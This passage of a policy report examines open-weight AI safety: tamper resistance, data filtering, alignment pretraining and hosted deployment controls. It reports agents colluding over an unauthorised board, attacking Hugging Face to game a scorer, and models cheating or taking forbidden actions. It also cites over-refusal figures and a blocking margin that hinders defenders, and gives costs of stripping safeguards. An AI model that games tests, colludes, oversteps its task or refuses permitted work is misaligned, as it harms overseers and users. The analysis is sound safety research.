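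| Defence | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

BECON protects the model almost completely against a short attack but hardly at all against a long one. RepNoise does better at 20 passes, but all three end with nearly the same result. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, and they suspect that current defences share a limit. BECON also lowered the model's score on a science test from 76% to 72%.

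A defence can also become easier to remove after release, because the weights stay the same while computing gets cheaper and researchers publish better attacks. TAR's reputation declined this way within about two years.

### Whether a higher price would stop hobbyists

Defenders of this research can accept all of this and still argue that making safeguards harder to remove is worthwhile. If removing them took weeks of skilled work, many hobbyists would give up, though a government programme would not.

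The reply is strongest for people who are not trying to remove the safeguards. Rosati and colleagues distinguish accidental misuse from deliberate attacks and consider slower training desirable against accidental misuse. Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence on a related case, in which a customer fine-tunes a model on mostly ordinary data. When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 10.7% of test requests, compared with 2.0% for a model protected by BECON. Their study treats the harmful examples as a deliberate attack, but a careless customer could include them by mistake.

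Hobbyists who want a model without safeguards can download a copy from someone else who has removed them. A defence that costs $50,000 to break would therefore stop these hobbyists only until one well-funded group broke it and shared the weights.

The hobbyist can also choose another model. Henderson and colleagues point out that restricting access to one model achieves little if an equally capable one is openly available. The same reasoning applies to tamper resistance. If competitors publish similar models without protection, a developer who protects its own may mainly change which model people misuse.

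The most direct test of how much these difficulties matter would give people with a hobbyist's skills and budget a defended model and an undefended one of equal ability, and ask them to remove the safeguards from both. The researchers would record money, hours, failed attempts and the quality of the result. Most of this research counts training steps instead, which is a poor substitute. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also consider it unclear whether the need to find suitable training data would hold an attacker back, and this test could help settle that question.

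Researchers could also track what happens after release. If good copies of defended models with the safeguards removed appeared within a week, as they might for undefended models, the defence would have done little. A six-month delay would be a benefit, even if every hobbyist could download a copy afterward. But the delay would count as a success only if it also reduced misuse overall, rather than just sending people to other models.

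Even strong evidence of this kind would support the reply only where the original safeguard works. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* assumes that the model is safe before anyone tampers with it. That assumption often fails for hacking. Kimi K3 refuses almost no hacking requests, so a hobbyist who wants to use it for hacking has almost no refusals to remove.

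## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The defences described so far guard knowledge that a model already has. Data filtering removes dangerous material before training, so someone who strips the refusals from a filtered model still has to supply the missing knowledge before the model can help with the dangerous subject.

Researchers broadly agree that restoring knowledge left out of a model's training data takes more work than removing its refusals. Their results seem to conflict on how much more work it takes, and on whether the difference grows or shrinks as models get larger.

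### How filtering works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe the process in detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted a language model that had little knowledge of the biology relevant to weapons but was otherwise normal.

They began with a screen that took little compute. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on worrying topics in biology, and a simple text search looked for those terms in every training document. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training set.

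Words such as "pathogen" also appear in harmless text, so the flagged documents needed closer review. The team trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples to estimate how likely each flagged document was to be hazardous, and discarded the documents that scored above a threshold. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

Finally, the team trained models from scratch on the remaining documents. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The team also trained one model on the unfiltered data for comparison. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the text search had flagged, more than 8% of the total. Even with this filter, the team found no loss of ability on subjects unrelated to biology.

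Restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing a model's refusals. Refusing is one habit that covers many subjects, so a little training can reverse it across all of them. Facts are more separate, so a model that learns the boiling point of one liquid still doesn't know that of another. To restore a missing subject, an attacker must find texts that cover it and train the model on enough of them.

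### Ten thousand steps of relearning

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter had removed. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as defences added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text left the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology unchanged, but it quickly undid a defence added after training.

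The team measured that knowledge mainly with a public multiple-choice test, but always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one such attack at about $50 of computing. They estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable texts. The estimate may be low, since the filtered models were still resistant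 when the attack ended. It is still less than the $500 of computing used to remove Kimi K2.5's refusals, though K2.5 is a far larger model.

The texts needed for relearning may cost more than the computing. The team borrowed documents and test questions from earlier research that had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and that material is fairly harmless. Collecting dangerous material would take more expertise. But nobody has established how good the material has to be for relearning to work, so the size of this obstacle is unknown. It is smaller for the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied, because most of the relevant data is already public.

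As with stripped models, only one group has to pay this price before everyone can download the result.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

The main weakness of filtering is that a model can use information it is given, even if it never learned it in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked them in two ways. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Like the unfiltered model, the filtered models did well on the open-book version, so they could still understand the facts that filtering had removed. A model connected to a search engine could find such papers itself.

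O'Brien and colleagues respond that such a model probably offers limited uplift, because a person with the same search engine could find the paper without it. This is convincing when the answer sits in one summary, the only case they tested, but less so when the user needs help to understand twenty papers, reconcile them and work out why an experiment failed. A person might find all twenty and still be unable to use them. The loophole probably widens as models get better at working with long documents.

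Combining filtering with a defence added after training helped. Models with both did badly on the open-book questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

### Finer filters and active suppression

A filter that keeps or discards whole documents will miss hazardous passages in otherwise harmless ones. Developers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, but it picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) use this example to argue for filtering individual tokens. Their classifier marks the tokens that belong to the unwanted subject. During training, the model either sees a blank in place of each marked token or sees the token without learning to predict it.

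Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. At the largest size, the model trained with medical tokens blanked out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. For the model trained with whole documents filtered out, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

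The results on relearning were more modest. In the 1.8-billion-parameter models, reversing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as reversing an unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge after training. Reversing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering therefore did not show the more than tenfold advantage it had in *Deep Ignorance*, though this test used another subject, smaller models and a different measure of success.

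*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with training against the filtered material, again using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It discards the most medical documents, up to 20% of all training tokens. Once every 50 training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the discarded documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. At about 1 billion parameters, a model trained this way needed 20 times as many tokens to relearn medicine as one trained with filtering alone.

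### What happens as models grow

Studies consistently find that filtering leaves larger models further behind their unfiltered counterparts. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found it up to 5 billion. They suspect that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning general language patterns, which it can do from any text. On this account, a larger model has already learned those patterns and gains more from specialised texts, so it loses more without them.

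Maiwald and colleagues found the same in protein language models, which train on amino acid sequences instead of text. They removed virus proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. For virus proteins, the improvement from the smallest model to the largest was only 36% as large with filtering as without it. For other proteins, it was 99% as large.

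The apparent conflict is over how hard it is to catch up. Rathi and Radford report that larger models need a smaller share of their original training to relearn the subject. Maiwald and colleagues report that relearning costs more in larger models, both in total and as a share. The total cost and the share are different quantities, and a simple approximation separates them:

$$C \approx 6NT, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{6NT}{6ND} = \frac{T}{D}$$

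$C$ is the number of calculations needed for relearning, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of relearning tokens and $D$ the number of tokens in the original training. Each token requires about six calculations per parameter. $C$ therefore depends on the size of the model, but as a share of the calculations in the original training it depends only on $T$ and $D$.

Glarou and Jaggi's models with filtering alone show how the total can rise while the share falls. The team trained every model on about 20 tokens per parameter.

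| | 113 million parameters | 1,030 million parameters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training tokens ($D$) | 2.26 billion | 20.6 billion | 9 times more |
| Relearning tokens ($T$) | 0.13 million | 0.10 million | about a quarter less |
| Relearning calculations ($6NT$) | 88 trillion | 618 trillion | 7 times more |
| Share of original training ($T/D$) | 0.0058% | 0.0005% | 12 times less |

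The larger model needed slightly fewer tokens for relearning, but each token took nine times as much compute to process, so the total compute for relearning rose. It fell as a share of the original training compute because the larger model had also been trained on nine times as much text.

The protein models differ in both respects. Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same 315 billion tokens, so $D$ was fixed. The number of relearning tokens, $T$, rose from roughly 0.3–0.5 billion at 150 million parameters to just over 1 billion at 650 million, so the total and the share rose together. At 3 billion parameters, their estimate is too imprecise to tell whether the number of tokens rose again.

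Part of the disagreement about the share therefore comes from how much text each team gave its larger models. But the difference in the direction of $T$ is real. Larger protein models learned faster per step, as larger text models seem to have done, but filtering also left them further behind, and the bigger gap outweighed the faster learning. In the text models with filtering alone, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

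For someone deciding whether to attempt an attack, the total computing required matters more, and it is very small in all these studies. Restoring the largest protein model took $47 to $79 of computing. At the chip speed assumed in that study, the 618 trillion calculations in the table would take about two seconds. The 20-fold improvement from active suppression raises this to about 40 seconds. That improvement corresponds to 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010% of the model's original training. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every model they tested caught up within the attacks they ran.

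Those few seconds probably understate the work needed to restore real skill. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted the text of medical journal articles as well as the unfiltered model did. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so an attacked model could improve its predictions partly by learning the style of journal articles. At the end of longer attacks, the actively suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than those with filtering alone.

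Roland and colleagues ran a test that is harder to pass on style alone, because their unfiltered models had trained on the same kinds of specialist papers that the test used. They retrained filtered models of every size on the same amount of text, about half a million tokens, and the larger models recovered less of what they had missed. They add that an attacker with far more text should expect at least partial success.

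Nobody has measured what relearning would cost in a leading model, so the share matters for estimating it. If training the model cost $100 million, relearning would cost $300,000 at the 0.3% share found in the 650-million-parameter protein model, or $500 at the 0.0005% in the table. A hobbyist could afford $500 but not $300,000, and the evidence does not show which figure is closer. The largest language models in these studies have 6.9 billion parameters, while leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions.

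The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn dangerous skills from just the few examples that a filter misses. They also found that even a small rise in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter filter can compensate, but it also discards more useful text. When Roland and colleagues hid half the labels, much of the unwanted material stayed in the training data, and the filtered model predicted text on the excluded subjects as well as a normal model that had completed 85% of its training.

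### Which dangers a filter can remove

Filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in few documents, and does much less about general tendencies. Models trained without toxic text have not consistently resisted tampering better than ordinary ones, and some were easier to manipulate with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't need specific knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, so there is no particular set of documents to remove.

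Filtering is most promising for specialised biology. Removing virus proteins from the training data hardly affected how well Maiwald and colleagues' models predicted other proteins. But Glarou and Jaggi's medical filter made 1-billion-parameter models noticeably worse at biology questions while barely affecting other subjects. A developer who filters out dangerous virology should expect the model to get somewhat worse at related biology, which is what many legitimate researchers want a model for.

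An average can also hide large gaps in protection, so a filter that looks effective overall may do little about the particular virus that worries a government. In one of the 3-billion-parameter protein models, a single family of viruses accounted for about three-quarters of the measured loss in predicting virus sequences. On the mutation tests, some other families showed almost no loss. Training on permitted data can also restore some of the lost ability. When a filtered model was trained on laboratory results for non-virus proteins, the gap in predicting virus mutations closed by 63% on one set of tests and 33% on another.

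Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering training data can build a durable safeguard when it removes an entire area of science or engineering, but not when it removes only a niche topic within one.

Hacking is probably the worst fit for filtering. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive security. There is good reason to doubt that it can, because programmers need to understand how someone could exploit a flaw in order to fix it, and attack and defence both depend on ordinary programming. Roland and colleagues filtered out cybersecurity research papers, and their models learned the field less well, but this treats the whole field as unwanted. Separating attack from defence within the field is a different task, and they warn that there may be no method that can cleanly separate skills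 that overlap this much.

Filtering also offers little protection against hacking, the kind of misuse in which open models have most visibly improved, because missing facts are not the main limit on how well models hack. The gpt-oss model that OpenAI trained for hacking failed mostly because it planned poorly and misused its tools. A developer cannot filter out planning ability without ruining the model for everyone else.

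### The disappointing result in gpt-oss

Filtering can also fail in biology. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filters for weapons-related material that it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but it did not, and gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict.

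The result is better evidence about halving data than about filtering. A model trained on half of a large collection can still learn most of its content, especially when the same facts appear in many documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the team tried to remove all the relevant text and accepted the loss of many harmless documents. The comparison with o4-mini also does not isolate the effect of the weapons filters.

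Casper and colleagues take the case as a sign that how well filtering works depends heavily on how the developer does it. Outsiders can seldom check the filtering because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they tested the result. Developers may also discover a failure only after a long training run, and fixing it then means training the model again.

### Why developers may choose not to filter

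Developers have stronger reasons to avoid filtering than its computing cost, which is minor. The first is the value of the data they would remove. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared models trained on a raw sample of the web with models trained on versions filtered for quality. Small models did better on filtered text, but models that were large enough and trained for long enough did better on the raw sample. Even documents with their words in random order helped these larger models.

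The study did not test filters for hazardous content, and removing a narrow subject discards far less data than the quality filters did, one of which removed 98% of the text. Mohri and colleagues also estimate that using all of a 240-trillion-token web collection could become the best choice only at around $10^{30}$ calculations, hundreds of thousands of times the computing used to train gpt-oss-120b. But if the result holds, developers will have a growing reason to keep everything they can collect.

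Competition gives developers another reason to leave dangerous knowledge in the training data. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The filters it lists removed duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and the company leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future models. Reflection AI judged the release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of models already available. By that standard, a developer gains little from removing knowledge that its rivals' models contain, and the removal still weakens its own model.

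Some developers filter their training data anyway. Maiwald and colleagues note that the makers of two open biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out many viruses. Both models are specialised tools, and a developer selling a general assistant to biologists would lose more by filtering.

A different design might reduce that loss. Roland and colleagues add small removable modules to a model, each for a subject such as virology, and direct most of what the model learns about that subject into its module. The developer could keep the complete model for vetted customers and delete the module before publishing the weights. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering, and one training run replaced five. The team has not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

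## What alignment still does when refusals can be removed

"Alignment" covers two aims that need to be considered separately once anyone can change a model's weights. One is to stop a user who wants to cause harm, the purpose of refusal training, tamper resistance and data filtering. The other is to make a model do what a well-meaning user or developer intends, such as reporting its results truthfully, staying within its task and stopping when told to.

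Easy removal defeats much of the effort to stop harmful users, because they have a reason to remove the safeguards, but it leaves most intended behaviour intact. A clinic that downloads a model to summarise patient records gains nothing by making it careless or dishonest. Similarly, a driver who wants to speed may disconnect a car's speed limiter but will keep the brakes.

Some behaviours serve both aims. A fraudster wants a model that tells him the truth and lies to his victims, so he has a reason to train away its honesty towards them but not towards himself. A behaviour is safe from deliberate removal only if the person who controls the weights benefits from it, and even then it can be damaged by accident. Some methods of removing refusals also worsen answers to ordinary questions, which may affect someone who downloads a stripped model just to avoid needless refusals.

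### Harm without a harmful user

In July 2026, some AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their ability to exploit flaws in programs. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with the safety organisation Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test. One agent had set up the board after deciding that it could not solve its task legitimately. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

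OpenAI had set the agents a legitimate test, and they attacked another company on their own initiative, so better refusals of harmful users would not have helped. The investigation covered one week and one company, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has had similar incidents, and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

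Less dramatic cheating seems to be widespread. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all the leading models that AISI tested on cybersecurity tried to cheat without being prompted to. AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out anyway. AISI treats its results as minimum estimates because its automatic monitor may miss cases. The Decoder reports that AISI also warns that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often.

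The developer of an open-weight model with this fault could not recall the copies already in use, but most users would want a correction, and many would probably install a more honest version. People who deliberately removed a model's refusals would not install a version that restores them.

### What fine-tuning does to honesty and reliability

Well-meaning users often fine-tune open-weight models for their own work, which can accidentally weaken refusals. Weaker refusals matter less to these users than whether fine-tuning also damages the behaviour they rely on.

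*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested this on two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Kaplan fine-tuned both on 6,000 medical questions with correct answers. One test then measured how often the models declined offers of more resources, access or independence than their task required, and another measured how often they refused harmful requests. The table shows the change from the original models in percentage points. Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this feature on and off.

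| Model | Declined unneeded resources or access | Refused harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | +1 | −9 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | +5 | −31 |
| Llama | −2 | −19 |

Harmless fine-tuning appears to have weakened refusals while leaving the models about as restrained as before, but the evidence is limited. The refusal test had only 35 requests, so its 9-point drop could be due to chance, and Kaplan had not planned these comparisons in advance. The restraint test could also have missed a drop of several points.

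*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning suppressed refusals in models that process sound, although the models could still detect that a request was harmful.

Honesty seems less likely than restraint to survive fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model for a specialist field can greatly reduce its honesty about what it doesn't know. This may happen for much the same reason that refusals weaken. Admitting ignorance is also a way of declining to answer, and training only on confident answers doesn't reinforce it. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also make models less factual and worse at judging their own confidence, especially when the training covers a narrow subject or new facts.

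Users can repair some of this damage. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* describes a method that returns the parts of the network most important for honesty to their earlier values and adjusts them to work with the newly trained parts. The method recovered honesty with almost no loss of performance on the specialist task. A company that wants reliable answers has good reason to use it, so research on such repairs can help even though nobody can force users to apply them.

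The quality of fine-tuning data may matter more than fine-tuning itself. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), mixing 1% misaligned examples into ordinary training data reduced honesty by 25% in a Qwen model and 8% in a Llama model. Fine-tuning on the ordinary data alone had slightly raised the Qwen model's honesty score, so the loss was more than 30% compared with that version.

A company might not notice such a change. Kaplan also trained models on mixtures of correct and subtly harmful medical advice. When three-quarters of the answers were harmful, Qwen became 30 points less likely to decline unneeded resources with reasoning off, but showed no detectable change with reasoning on. In another test, a few sentences of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the shift. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a model could pass its safety test and then behave differently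 in use. Kaplan recommends testing models with reasoning both on and off.

### Whether earlier training lasts longer

If training added at the end is fragile, a developer could try to shape a model's values earlier. Alignment pretraining does this by adding texts about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data, from which the model learns language and facts. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, suggests that the resulting behaviour may be harder to remove than ordinary safeguards. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two earlier studies that support the general idea that behaviour learned in pretraining is hard to remove.

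Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For one of them, about 1% of the training text was artificial documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. The team then gave the models short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which typically helped the AI deceive people, gain power or avoid shutdown. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents. On questions for which the team had written no documents, the rates were 40% and 6%.

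Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped less, lowering the rate from 45% to 31%. Filtering the training text may therefore work better for limiting a model's dangerous knowledge than for shaping its behavior, where adding good examples seems more useful.

The difference between the models persisted after later training. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with alignment pretraining chose the bad action 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%. Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 728 million tokens of harmless coding and multiple-choice material. The rates stayed roughly the same, both for models with alignment pretraining and for those without it. The test therefore shows that the effect can last through harmless fine-tuning, but not that it lasts longer than the effects of training added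 at the end.

Alignment pretraining gave no consistent protection against harmful data. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all of the models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. One model with alignment pretraining recommended "absolute censorship" after training on risky financial advice. Someone who wanted a misaligned model would therefore have had little trouble making one.

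Later studies raise doubts about the benefits even without such an attack. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same kind of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, adding them between pretraining and reasoning training. One version was trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems and another on documents about badly behaved ones. After reasoning training, the two versions still differed as expected on questions close to the documents, though by less than Tice and colleagues had found. On more realistic conversations, they mostly scored about the same. Neither differed significantly from a version trained without such documents when scores were averaged over tasks in which the model acted as an agent.

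In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens when later training conflicts slightly with earlier lessons. They invented a shipping business in which a model assigns crews to voyages. A model with about 110 billion parameters first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fairness charter. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. In new cases where the two differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, the figure dropped to 13%.

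A company could easily make this mistake, because its records might include a few decisions in which staff broke a rule to save money, and the model could learn from them. Asking the model about its values would not reveal the problem, because in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues used public methods. They expect that leading developers have better ones.

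Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had more encouraging results in *Model Spec Midtraining*, where models read documents about the written rules for their behaviour before the usual alignment training. They report that this substantially reduced misaligned behaviour by agents, and that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which rules they had read about.

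Training added late can also last. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small amount of practice in honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare into a model's later training. The model did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception and of cheating for a higher score, than a model given the same amount of training without this material. In a separate test, fine-tuning on inaccurate medical advice worsened the model's behaviour outside medicine much less than it worsened a comparison model's. But this comparison model had received none of this stage of training, so the protection might come from the stage in general and not from the added material.

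Whether a model keeps its values seems to depend more on what later training teaches than on how early it learned them. Taken together, these studies don't show that learning values earlier makes them last longer. Good conduct can survive a lot of harmless training, but a small amount of conflicting data may undo it. This is fairly good news for well-meaning users who check their data, but it offers little protection against someone who sets out to change the model's values.

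### One copy with harmful goals

Suppose a million people run copies of a powerful open-weight model, and each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a serious accident. On average, they would cause ten accidents a year. Alignment research that made every copy ten times safer would reduce that to one. Now suppose one more person removes the safeguards from another copy and trains it to help kill as many people as possible. Making the other million copies safer would not reduce the danger from that one.

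This is the strongest objection to relying on alignment. The February 2026 essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* applies it to whole companies. Even if Anthropic kept full control of its own models, people around the world would still run powerful open models, many with few or no controls. The essay is generally sympathetic to open models, but it argues that there is no plan for dealing with this.

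The essay quotes a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. He imagined a minor lab releasing an open-weight model in 2028 that matched the best model from February 2027. By then, he said, governments and companies would have far stronger systems, which would probably detect any terrorist group using the open-weight model to build a biological weapon. If a group did succeed, the stronger systems would be able to identify ways to stop the weapon or at least limit the damage. Kokotajlo said he was not confident of this.

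The reply works only if the defenders' systems are far enough ahead when the attack comes. According to the essay, closed models lead by 6 to 12 months, which is probably not enough. Kokotajlo's answer depends on progress becoming so fast that a lead of about a year is decisive. If dangerous open models arrive before that happens, the reply offers no protection in the meantime.

Defenders also have to deploy their systems in time and see what attackers are doing. The essay argues that this would require nearly worldwide surveillance of people who use open models. No country could impose that alone, and many people who worry about AI also fear its use for mass surveillance. Defences that don't depend on finding the attacker, such as better protection against disease, avoid this difficulty, but somebody still has to build them before the attack.

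Even a much stronger system may not be able to prevent every kind of harm. Containing an outbreak takes vaccines and staff as well as knowledge, and some damage may happen before anyone notices the attack.

Finally, a defence that relies on stronger AI systems is safe only if those systems are aligned. A government that gives AI agents access to its intelligence data and military networks needs them to stay within their instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went beyond theirs, although they came from one of the leading developers. Even so, aligning everyone else's copy of a model cannot remove the danger from one that has been deliberately misaligned.

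### Which research keeps its value

Research that only makes refusals more precise or harder to bypass with prompts loses most of its value against determined users once the weights are public. The refusals still discourage casual misuse, and the research keeps more of its value for closed models, where users cannot alter the weights directly.

Research on making models honest, calibrated in their confidence, open to correction and less likely to cheat keeps most of its value, because the people who run a model want it to have these qualities. So do methods that preserve these qualities during fine-tuning, restore them afterwards or detect their loss. These methods become more important as more people modify models, since the original developer's tests provide little information about a version that someone else has retrained.

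Alignment pretraining and training a model to resist harmful data could protect a company that trains on a few bad examples by mistake, even if an attacker could defeat them by training for longer. Developers should judge these methods by how well they prevent accidents, and the evidence on that is still mixed.

Research that makes models more reliable, for example by correcting the poor planning of OpenAI's hacking version of gpt-oss, helps criminals using copies whose safeguards have been removed as well as honest users. Tice and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own work, since people with bad intentions could use any method of shaping a model's values to instil their own. For most uses the benefits probably outweigh the harm, because honest users far outnumber criminals. That reasoning is much weaker for biological weapons, where a single successful attack could kill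 a great many people.

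## Controls that companies place around models they host

Companies that host models can add deployment controls that run on their own machines. An attacker can't switch these off, even if he could train the refusals out of his own copy of the model. The companies check who is asking, screen requests and answers, and watch how each account behaves over time. Skilled testers still get past these controls, often within hours. But the host can find out, fix the weakness and ban the account, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy.

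### One request through a hosted service

Suppose the man who wants to lock a hospital's files tries GPT-5.6, a family of closed models that OpenAI made broadly available in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the checks he would face.

The first control is vetting users. Anyone can use the ordinary version of a model, but OpenAI reserves the most sensitive help with hacking and biology for people and organisations it has vetted. Vetting establishes who someone is, which is only indirect evidence of what they intend. Legitimate researchers have to apply, prove their identity and accept stricter account security, or use the ordinary version.

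Next, a fast classifier checks only whether the man's message concerns hacking or dangerous biology. If it does, a slower model rates how dangerous the exchange is and can block the answer. At this stage the system has little information beyond his words, and a security teacher might use similar ones.

The model can also refuse a request after weighing the whole conversation, including the user's stated reason, but it cannot check whether that reason is true. Refusals used to hinder honest biologists much more often. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.4 refused about 30% of harmless biology requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the new family, refused about 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most dangerous biology requests safely 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.4, at 96.1%.

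While Sol writes its answer, additional classifiers monitor its internal activity for patterns that tend to precede harmful content. If they find one, the service pauses the answer until a separate check either blocks it or lets it continue. These classifiers can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question, but they also cause delays and wrongly block some answers. OpenAI lets users retry a blocked request with a less capable model.

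On a deliberately difficult set of hacking examples, checks on users' messages caught 74.9% of the dangerous cases, checks on the model's answers caught 79.8%, and the two together caught 80.6%. If they had failed independently, they would have caught about 95% together, so they evidently miss many of the same cases. For biology, the two together caught 94.8%. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

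Account monitoring covers more than one conversation. A user who splits his ransomware into ten harmless-looking programming questions may pass every earlier check, but the pattern across his requests can reveal what he is building. Monitoring also reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic began keeping customer data for 30 days for Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model in June 2026, so that it could investigate attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy hurt the company commercially.

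If OpenAI's systems flag an account often enough, the company can restrict it, ask the user to apply for vetted access or ban it. OpenAI calls this a coarse tool and expects it to affect some people doing valuable defensive work. Many people reach the model through another company's app. If the app doesn't label each user's traffic, OpenAI can't single out one user, and its response may affect all the app's customers. A determined person may also return after a ban by opening a new account.

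### The cost of a wide safety margin

Hacking requests are hard to screen because attack and defence overlap, which also makes hacking hard to filter out of training data. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories. Its classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and allow benign ones, such as fixing a known flaw. Between these are high-risk uses, such as breaking into a client's network with permission to test it, and low-risk uses, such as finding flaws that other models can already find.

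Anthropic aims to block all the high-risk activities until it can better verify who is asking. It also blocks a large fraction of the low-risk ones as a safety margin, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier still gets nothing very dangerous. This margin mostly hinders professional defenders, who need help with tasks that look suspicious.

### Fixing a safeguard after it fails

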